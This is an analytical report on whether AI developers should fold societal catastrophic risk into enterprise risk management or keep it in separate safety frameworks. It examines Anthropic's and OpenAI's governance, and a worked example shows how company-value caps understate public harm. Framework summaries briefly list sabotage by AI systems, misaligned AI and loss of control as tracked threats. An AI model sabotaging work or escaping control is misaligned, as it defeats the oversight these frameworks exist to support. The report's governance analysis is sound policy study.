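# Catastrophic AI risk in corporate risk management or in a separate safety framework

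## Corporate risk registers and AI safety frameworks

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is how a company finds, ranks and treats anything that could affect its objectives, from a lawsuit to a warehouse fire. The company records these risks in a risk register, which lists each one's likelihood, impact, owner and treatment. Since 2023, several companies that develop advanced AI have also published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The earliest was the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

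A corporate risk register mostly tracks how an event would harm the company. An AI safety framework deals with societal catastrophic risk, which means the risk of mass death, very large damage or loss of control over AI. These harms would fall mainly on people outside the company.

### One ordinary risk in the register

The most widely used definition of ERM comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, an American body that issues guidance on corporate controls. COSO describes ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices that an organisation builds into its strategy "with a purpose of managing risk in creating, preserving, and realizing value". *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes that definition and explains how ERM works. It is for security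 staff whose risks have to be included in a company-wide register. The guide describes ERM as protecting an organisation's mission, finances and reputation, and its model register has an impact column for each.

Suppose an AI company rents most of its computing power from one cloud provider. The infrastructure team first describes the risk as a full scenario in which the provider's main data centre fails, the company's chatbot goes offline for a week, and business customers demand refunds. Quinn and colleagues point out that nobody can analyse a bare worry such as "floods". The team then estimates a 10% chance of the scenario in any year and a loss of $40 million if it happens. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an exposure of $4 million a year. Many companies instead rate likelihood and impact as "low", "moderate" or "high" and read the exposure off a grid.

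Every entry has a risk owner, the person accountable for it, who must choose a response. The standard choices are to accept the risk, transfer part of its consequences to someone else, mitigate it, or avoid it. Here the owner is the head of infrastructure, who mitigates the risk by signing a standby contract with a second provider, which would cut the loss to $15 million, and transfers part of it by buying insurance that would pay $5 million of that. The residual risk is a 10% chance of losing $10 million, or an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the contract and insurance together cost $1.5 million a year, the company spends that amount to reduce its expected loss by $3 million a year.

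Whether the remaining risk is small enough depends on the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk its leaders are willing to take to pursue its objectives. Leaders usually turn a broad appetite into narrower tolerances. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that an email service should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that it should never go down for more than five minutes in core hours. If the AI company's leaders have decided that no supplier failure may cost more than $12 million, the head of infrastructure can accept the remaining $10 million, keep monitoring the provider and leave the entry open.

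The enterprise risk officer then merges every department's register, puts the scores on a common scale and ranks the results. Senior executives and the board see a shorter list, sometimes a top ten. A supplier failure is hard to compare with a staff shortage, so companies often translate both into money, including the cost of a damaged reputation. The board uses the ranking to divide budgets and decide which projects to speed up, delay or cancel.

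Auditors call the usual division of labour the three lines model. The first line is the staff who run an activity and own its risks, such as the head of infrastructure. The second line is the risk officers who monitor and challenge those staff. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and checks for the board whether the whole process works.

### Two definitions of risk

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard known as ISO 31000, provides guidelines for managing the risks that organisations face. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the definition includes opportunities, such as a product that might sell far better than forecast.

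Safety engineers define risk differently. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is joint guidance from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. This definition excludes potential gains and does not refer to anyone's objectives.

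The cloud failure barely counts as a risk under Guide 51, since it costs money but hurts nobody. A model that gives a novice usable instructions for growing a pathogen is a grave risk under Guide 51, whoever pays for the damage. Under ISO 31000, the seriousness of each risk depends on the company's objectives. Those can include health and safety, so a company could adopt "cause no mass deaths" as an objective and also record the model as a grave risk, though ISO 31000 doesn't require that objective.

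The two texts also differ on who decides how much risk is too much. A company's own leaders set its risk appetite. Guide 51 instead uses tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Under Guide 51, cost effectiveness and suitability for purpose can also count in setting that level, which weakens the contrast, but the reference point is still society rather than the firm.

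The choice of definition has its largest practical effect on what a company may do about a risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an identical reprint of ISO's risk vocabulary, lists seven forms of risk "treatment":

- avoiding the activity;
- taking more risk to pursue an opportunity;
- removing the source of the risk;
- changing its likelihood;
- changing its consequences;
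- sharing it with others, for instance through insurance;
- retaining it by informed decision.

Guide 51 provides only for risk reduction, in a fixed order of priority. Safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use the term "risk mitigation" instead of "risk treatment" to exclude options such as transfer and acceptance, which do not themselves reduce harm. Insurance made sense in the cloud example because the company was the party that stood to lose. If the same company insures itself against lawsuits over an epidemic that its model helped to start, its own expected loss and the residual risk in its register fall, but the expected number of deaths stays the same.

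The standards can be used together. ISO/IEC's earlier *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. Ziosi and colleagues take the stages of their process from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority for the content. The sequence of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks works with either definition of risk. A problem arises when a company applies the general definition to hazards to the public but considers only its own objectives.

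### The parts of a safety framework

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe these frameworks as risk management policies for keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI at an acceptable level. There was no universal standard for "acceptable" at the time, so each developer set its own. They count a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Legislators have since written their own definitions.

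In the pathogen example, the developer begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to the disaster. Someone with basic scientific training uses the model to make a known biological agent and releases it. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. METR, a research organisation that helped to invent this type of policy, quotes many of these thresholds in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR reviewed, a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological threats.

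Evaluations then test whether a model has reached the threshold. One kind, the uplift trial, measures how much access to the model helps people with a dangerous task. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds deployment safeguards, which limit who can use the model and what it will help with. The developer also adds security measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

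OpenAI's halting conditions ruled out deploying a model at the "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, they required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

METR checked twelve published policies for each of these parts in December 2025:

| Element | What the policy contains | Policies with it, of 12 |
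|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on dangerous use | 12 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
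| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on the model | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |

Set beside the supplier entry, the order of steps is familiar. Alaga and colleagues themselves note that identification, assessment, mitigation and governance are all in ISO 31000 too. But at no point did anyone multiply a probability by a loss. The trigger is something the model can do, and the response follows from an "if-then" rule fixed in advance. A second judgement comes after the safeguards are in place, when the developer decides whether the residual risk is low enough to go ahead. (How to set these limits is a dispute of its own.)

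The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has explained why developers wanted a separate safety framework even though many already had broad risk policies. The Forum believes conventional methods may not be adequate for a few risks that are severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and greater with the new model than with existing tools. AI developers have no record of model-assisted epidemics from which to estimate the chance of one, as nuclear engineers have for component failures, so their estimates are mostly qualitative and rely on expert opinion. They also have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. These are good reasons for special methods of assessment, but they leave open whether the results should sit outside the company's ordinary risk process. The Forum itself describes the frameworks as an additional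 layer of scrutiny.

### Adoption from 2023 to 2026

METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, promising to publish their own frameworks by February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

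By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the safety frameworks they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published none, including Mistral, from France, and Zhipu (now Z.ai), from China. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Most of these practices remained voluntary, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

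A company can publish a safety framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found companies' commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. It also found that a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, including five from the series that began in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a red line, and that some of them now made a pause depend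 on what competitors did. METR's counts of halting conditions predate most of these changes, so they probably make current policies look stricter than they are.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades are expert judgements, but the basic facts of adoption are easy to check. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none, and the Institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. Even among the leaders, it found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A mature enterprise risk management (ERM) system is supposed to provide the last two routinely.

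A developer may therefore have a risk register that reaches the board and influences budgets but measures risk mainly by what the company would lose. It may also have a safety framework that starts from harm to the public but may have no firm place in the company's decisions. Should the developer include societal catastrophic risk in its enterprise risk management, or keep it under a separate framework with its own thresholds?

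## Ways to join or separate the two, and what AI developers do

Putting a societal catastrophic risk into ERM sounds like one decision. A company that tries it has to make at least five:

- which definition of harm to use;
- which scale to grade severity on;
- which threshold marks a risk as too large to accept;
- who owns the risk, and which board committee oversees that owner;
- who audits the controls, and who receives the reports.

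A company can join the two processes on some of these points and separate them on others, so people who disagree about "integration" may not disagree about much. For example, one company could satisfy both a biosecurity researcher who opposes integration because she doesn't want the harm of an epidemic measured in dollars and an auditor who supports it because he wants to check that the safety team ran its tests.

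### The five choices

In the earlier example of a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen, a register entry based on the company's own objectives may list lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, while an entry based on injury to people lists illness and deaths. Both can be accurate, and a company can easily have both, one written by its lawyers and the other by its safety team. So an "AI misuse" entry in a corporate register is poor evidence that the company has integrated the societal risk. The entry may cover only the firm loss, meaning what the event would cost the company and its owners.

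A company can include deaths in its risk register and still rate their severity badly. Suppose it rates severity from 1 to 5, and a 5 means any loss above $500 million. A failed data-centre project that wastes $600 million and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would both get a 5. The company could add higher grades, perhaps starting at the 10,000 deaths or $100 billion that Alaga and colleagues use to mark a catastrophe. Or it could rate public harms on a separate scale, which would keep the epidemic distinct from the data centre, but the company would lose the single ranked list that helps its board decide where to spend the next million dollars.

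A company can set a firm threshold for catastrophic risk without using a separate scale. Leaders can revise a risk appetite when an opportunity looks good enough, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to hold whatever the opportunity. But a company could keep epidemics on its ordinary five-point scale and add a rule that nobody may accept a serious chance of mass death in exchange for revenue. That company would have a more integrated process and a firmer limit than one with an entirely separate framework whose thresholds the chief executive may waive.

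Who owns catastrophic risk matters most when safety costs money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a launch that customers expect and for which the company has already reserved computing power. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the chief financial officer sees a shortfall for the quarter. The chief executive may be the first person to hear both sides if safety and finance report separately. With one risk officer following both, the company can budget for a delay before anyone asks for one. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, wants finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash and pay.

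The reporting lines for catastrophic AI risk and other corporate risks always meet somewhere, because the chief executive and the full board answer for everything a company does. The chief executive's signature on a safety decision is therefore weak evidence of integration. A more useful test is the lowest level at which one person or committee handles both ordinary business risks, such as a cloud contract, and catastrophic ones, such as a pathogen. That might be a chief risk officer with a staff and a budget at one company, or a board that meets a few times a year at another.

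Internal audit could check a safety framework much as it checks anything else. An auditor can confirm that the company ran its biological tests before release and that whoever approved the release had the authority to do so. But judging whether the tests were hard enough requires a biologist or an AI evaluator, so a company that uses internal audit for its safety framework may still need outside specialists. Public reporting can also be separate from auditing. A developer might publish a long account of its catastrophic risks without its audit committee ever discussing it, or give the committee a frank account and not publish it.

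### Absorbed, standalone and linked arrangements

If each of the five choices had only two answers, a company would have 32 possible combinations. Three of them define the range of the debate. In an absorbed arrangement, the company handles societal risks entirely within ERM, while in a standalone arrangement it handles them entirely outside ERM. In a linked arrangement, societal risks have their own thresholds but share ownership, reporting and audit with ERM.

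| Choice | Absorbed | Standalone | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Effect on the company's objectives | Harm to the public | Harm to the public |
| Severity scale | The register's common scale | Its own scale | Its own scale |
| Threshold | Risk appetite | Thresholds fixed in the safety framework | Thresholds fixed in the safety framework |
| Owner and board committee | The same as for other enterprise risks | Separate safety officers and a separate committee | Shared with other enterprise risks |
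| Audit and reporting | Internal audit and the ordinary risk report | Separate reviewers and reports | Shared, with specialist reviewers where needed |

The linked arrangement divides the list this way to try to avoid both dilution and siloing. The definition, scale and threshold determine how large a risk looks and when it is too large. If those three are based on the firm's own losses, the company may understate the harm to everyone else, which is called dilution. The owner, the committee and the auditor determine whether anyone with money and authority acts on the result. Siloing occurs when they work apart from the rest of the company.

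Sharing an owner and a board committee between corporate risk management and the safety framework gives safety staff and the people who control the budget a way to reach each other. However, a risk owner with revenue targets might press the safety team to interpret a threshold leniently, and a committee with many other risks on its agenda might spend very little time on the safety framework.

Corporate risk management and a safety framework are meaningfully linked when information from one changes decisions in the other. For example, a failed evaluation would alter the revenue forecast, or a cut to the security budget would lead the company to reconsider its decision to release a model. If the safety team only sends the enterprise risk officer a yearly line saying that catastrophic AI risk is managed, the two processes share little beyond that document.

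Many companies will fit none of the three exactly. A developer might define harm as injury to the public, write careful thresholds, and then let its chief executive waive them for a particular launch. It would have a standalone framework on paper but make decisions according to its risk appetite, so the five answers are more informative than the label.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, complicates the definition of harm because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors have duties beyond profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

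If that purpose counts among Anthropic's objectives in the sense of ISO 31000, an epidemic would be a grave corporate risk for Anthropic even if the company paid no damages. A company with this charter could in principle manage catastrophic AI risk within its corporate risk management without measuring that risk only by the company's own losses.

The charter is a weak guarantee that it would do so. Experts told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023 when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over its board. It wrote that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public's interests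 but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The company has since begun reporting annually on its progress towards its charter, with closing commentary from the Trust. In the first report, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself on five "pillars", starting with whether anyone has solved the technical problems of AI safety. These pillars are broad aims, and a board would struggle to use them as limits on a particular model.

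Anthropic has two safety frameworks. On its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that reflects what it believes best practice should be. It uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, to meet legal requirements such as SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

The Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework cover different hazards. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields such as AI development. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyberattacks also appear in the share-sale filing. As Sharma describes it, a specialist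 team examines each model before release for abilities that could help attackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold the model. Any proposal to merge Anthropic's safety framework with ERM therefore has to specify which framework it means.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links thresholds for a model's capabilities and uses to required safeguards, while the compliance framework sorts capabilities into tiers. Neither grades harm mainly in money. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which set out its threat models and safeguards, the overall level of risk, and its decisions about whether to continue. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, devotes one of its four main parts to these reports.

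An unfavorable Risk Report doesn't automatically stop Anthropic from going ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI of the first version in the current series, describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Ordinary ERM also allows leaders to accept a risk they dislike, as long as they record the decision.

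#### Who decides at Anthropic

Sharma explains that under the Risk Report process, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer's role is part of the safety framework. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also responsible for sales, fundraising and the rest of the business, so he takes part in both safety and commercial decisions.

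A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This extra check is sensible because competitive pressure makes the argument attractive and any developer can use it. Sharma still wants to know how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust, and who ensures the approvals come before the release.

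The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust fills both their seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an account by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Neither works in Anthropic's management, which gives the committee some independence from the people whose decisions it oversees. Sharma reports that the filing gives the committee the duty of helping to oversee model safety and security, which is a looser role than approving each release.

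Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate in the filing to send the release of a dangerous model to the board. Sharma's account doesn't contradict him, because it takes the names of the decision-makers from the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is easier to change than a charter, and Anthropic revises it often.

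#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is the most unusual part of Anthropic's structure, and the company's argument for it is relevant to whether catastrophic risk should be treated separately. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does to them, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that the greater this harm to outsiders is, the less ordinary corporate governance will serve the public. Its examples were pollution, the financial risks that banks create and weapons manufacture, and it expected AI's effects to be larger than any before them.

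Anthropic responded by changing who chooses its directors. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Anthropic didn't expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the Trust to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure that leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else. So apart from its power to approve certain Risk Reports, the Trust affects safety decisions mainly through the directors it appoints.

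When Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. By early October 2026, however, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, loops reports. That left the board evenly split between three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Since the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has held 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a detailed commentary on the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders will find it hard to defend the Trust in court because, as Sharma notes, to enforce the trust agreement they must hold at least 10% of a defined group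 of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit.

The trustees' expertise also matters, especially when they have to approve a Risk Report, because they would need either technical knowledge or advisers who are independent of the people who wrote it. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Anthropic originally planned for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In July 2026, when it announced that the economist Ben Bernanke was joining, it named four trustees and described their combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

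#### Audit and reporting at Anthropic

Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months and shares it with the board and the Trust. The transparency page describes the reports as subject to review by independent external parties. According to GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, one commitment to such a review applies only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy through an anonymous channel.

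Anthropic is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Its compliance team works on such certifications, so ordinary corporate assurance does extend to Anthropic's AI work. However, the standard covers AI governance in general, and certification is much weaker evidence than a direct test of whether a safeguard would stop someone from making a weapon.

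The audit committee's remit would be the best evidence of whether Anthropic's arrangement is linked or close to standalone. It is linked if the committee receives evidence on whether the safeguards work, and close to standalone if the committee oversees only the accounts and financial controls, because the company then checks its safety framework through a separate channel. The remit of the safety and risk committee is also unclear, since its name would suit a body that oversees only models or one that oversees the whole risk register. Anthropic does have its own thresholds for societal risk, and its chief executive takes part in decisions on both kinds of risk.

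### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. To this extent the structure resembles Anthropic's, where the chief executive also decides after specialists give their advice.

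The difference is in who oversees the chief executive. Since October 2025, OpenAI's commercial operations have been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, a power that OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general.

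A model must meet OpenAI's own safety thresholds before release, but the committee, as a second check, can still use its own judgement to halt a model that meets them. In a typical company, by contrast, the owner of a risk that falls within the agreed risk appetite can simply accept it.

OpenAI has placed this oversight in its Foundation, a separate legal entity from the company that sells the product, which puts it far outside the ordinary chain of command. However, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial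 board.

Directors who sit on both boards may give safety less weight than directors with no commercial role. But they also know the company's budget, launch plans and promises to customers, and a committee without this information might learn of a dangerous release too late to do much about it. Christiano's position as an observer is a compromise, since he can hear the commercial discussion without taking responsibility for its results.

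OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about relying on any formal power to say no. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, so the episode didn't test whether a halt on safety grounds would hold. But it showed that staff and investors can defeat a board that is acting within its legal powers, and a committee that halted an important release might face opposition from the same two groups.

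The five choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Catastrophic harm to the public; the charter also makes humanity's benefit a company purpose | Severe harm to the public, such as a novice making a known biological threat |
| Severity scale | Capability tiers and an overall risk level in each Risk Report | "High" and "Critical" capability levels |
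| Threshold | Thresholds for capabilities and uses that call for set safeguards | Capability levels that call for safeguards; the safety committee can halt a model that meets the requirements |
| Owner and board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board safety and risk committee; board and Trust approval in special cases | Chief executive or a designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
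| Audit and reporting | Regular Risk Reports to the board, the Trust and the public; outside review under some conditions | The Safety Advisory Group assesses models inside the company |

OpenAI and Anthropic both clearly separate the definition, the scale and the threshold from any measure of firm loss, so neither has an absorbed arrangement on paper. Their ownership arrangements are harder to classify, because each company involves the chief executive in the safety decision and then adds a body with some independence above that person. Whether each company's arrangement is "standalone" or "linked" depends on whether its ordinary risk officers and internal auditors have any part in the process. Aprill notes that this is generally hard to judge from outside because the law doesn't require these companies to disclose very much.

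### Companies with several businesses

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly develop AI models, but at Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, AI is one business among several. This adds a level to each of the five choices. The unit that builds the models may have its own thresholds and safety officers, while the group's risk register also covers advertising, warehouses or rockets. Such a company could link its safety framework and risk management well within the AI unit and still send almost none of the results to the group's directors.

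A company's size could help or hurt its management of catastrophic AI risk. A 90-day delay to a new model would hold back the main product of a company like Anthropic, whereas Amazon would still sell groceries and Meta would still sell advertisements. A large group can therefore wait more easily, if its leaders want to. But its board also has to divide its time among the risks of every unit. If the group ranks them all by their effect on total profit, a hazard that would rank first at a specialist developer might not reach the top ten.

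Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have each published a safety framework. These documents are good evidence of how a company defines catastrophic harm and what thresholds it has announced, but weaker evidence of who in the group can stop a release. A framework might give the decision to a senior executive, for example, without identifying the board committee that supervises the executive or the auditor who checks the records. To find this out, an outsider also has to read the board's committee charters and the annual report. Even then, a charter shows which directors should receive the information but doesn't prove that they use it.

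At SpaceX, which owns xAI, who controls the company may matter more than how the risk process is designed. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May before its share sale, lists Elon Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board. His shares also let him decide shareholder votes, including the election of directors. Because of that control, SpaceX said it would rely on exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. KSL reports that Anthropic also uses such an exemption, to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee. But Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board.

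Suppose xAI's safety staff recommended a halt and Musk disagreed. The directors who could overrule him would owe their seats to his votes, whether SpaceX kept catastrophic AI risk in the same register as launch failures or gave it a separate framework and committee.

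## How counting company losses can understate public harm

Whoever has the final say at an AI company will often work from a ranked list of risks, and the order of that list depends on what the company counts as a loss. The main argument against putting societal catastrophic risk on such a list concerns dilution, the understating of a public danger because the company scores it by its own losses. The argument has three premises:

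- A corporate risk register ranks events by firm loss.
- A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth.
- The worst AI catastrophes would cost society far more than any company is worth.

If all three hold, the register gives too little weight to the worst catastrophes, and the company spends too little on preventing them. Even a careful, honest risk officer who estimates every probability correctly could produce a ranking that is wrong for the public.

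### The cap on firm loss

Let L be the harm that an event does to society, expressed in money, and W the value of the company. The company's expected loss is then at most

E[min(L, W)]

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the two amounts and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the harm is smaller than the company's value, all of it counts. If the harm is larger, only W counts, however large the harm is.

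The company's actual loss may be well below this limit, for example because victims can't prove that its model was involved. The formula assumes that a company never loses more than society does, which isn't always true. A scandal that injures nobody can send customers to a rival, so that the company loses much more than society does. This exception doesn't affect the argument about catastrophes, because even the worst scandal can't cost the owners more than W.

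A hypothetical AI company worth $500 billion has two entries in its risk register, one for a failure in its supply of computing power and the other for a catastrophe that its model helps to cause.

| | Supply failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cost to society | $20 billion | $10 trillion |
| Cost to the company | $20 billion | At most $500 billion |
| Expected cost to society | $1 billion | $10 billion |
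| Expected cost to the company | $1 billion | At most $0.5 billion |

The catastrophe is ten times as serious for society as the supply failure, but it ranks second in the company's risk register, where its expected loss is at most half that of the supply failure.

Suppose the company could halve the chance of the catastrophe with a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year. The safeguard would save society $5 billion a year in expected harm, five times its cost. But it would save the company at most $0.25 billion a year, so a company that considers only its own losses would turn it down.

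A small change in the estimated probability could reverse the order of the two entries. If the chance of the catastrophe were 0.25% a year instead of 0.1%, the company's expected loss could reach $1.25 billion and the catastrophe would rank first. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event precisely enough to tell those two figures apart. At any probability, though, the company counts no more than five cents of each dollar of harm.

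The cap also removes any financial reason for the company to make a ruinous event smaller. A different safeguard, such as an early-warning system, might limit the harm from the catastrophe to $1 trillion without making it less likely. That would reduce society's expected harm by $9 billion a year but save the company nothing, because it would lose $500 billion in either case.

#### How the company's value changes the result

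Real AI companies can be worth much more than $500 billion. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported for the Associated Press. A year and a half earlier its value was about $60 billion, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurance for AI developers by a researcher at a company that works on such insurance. The same catastrophe and the same safeguard look very different at different company values:

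| Company's value | Expected firm loss from the catastrophe, at most | Saving from the $1 billion safeguard, at most | Ranks above the supply failure? | Company buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.03 billion | No | No |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | No | No |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | Yes | No |
| $3 trillion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes |

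At Anthropic's new value, the catastrophe would rank first in the register, but the company would still reject the safeguard. A high rank therefore doesn't guarantee enough spending. Firm loss is also an odd measure of public danger, because the entry for the catastrophe grows 25-fold between the table's first and third rows while the threat to the public stays the same.

The cap matters only for harms that exceed the company's value, and many events that people call catastrophes are smaller than that. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung set their threshold for a catastrophic risk at $100 billion in economic costs, which is a fifteenth of Anthropic's value. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide, which a large AI company could in principle pay. Trout also cites an estimate that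 the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, which no company could pay.

A company may still undercount harms between those two sizes because it expects to pay for only part of the damage, since a criminal may have carried out the attack and several companies' models may have contributed. Better liability rules could narrow that gap, but they couldn't make a company pay more than it has.

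### The judgment-proof problem

Economists have studied this cap since the 1980s. They call a person or company "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, trace the first analyses to Summers in 1983, Landes and Posner in 1984, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School in 1986.

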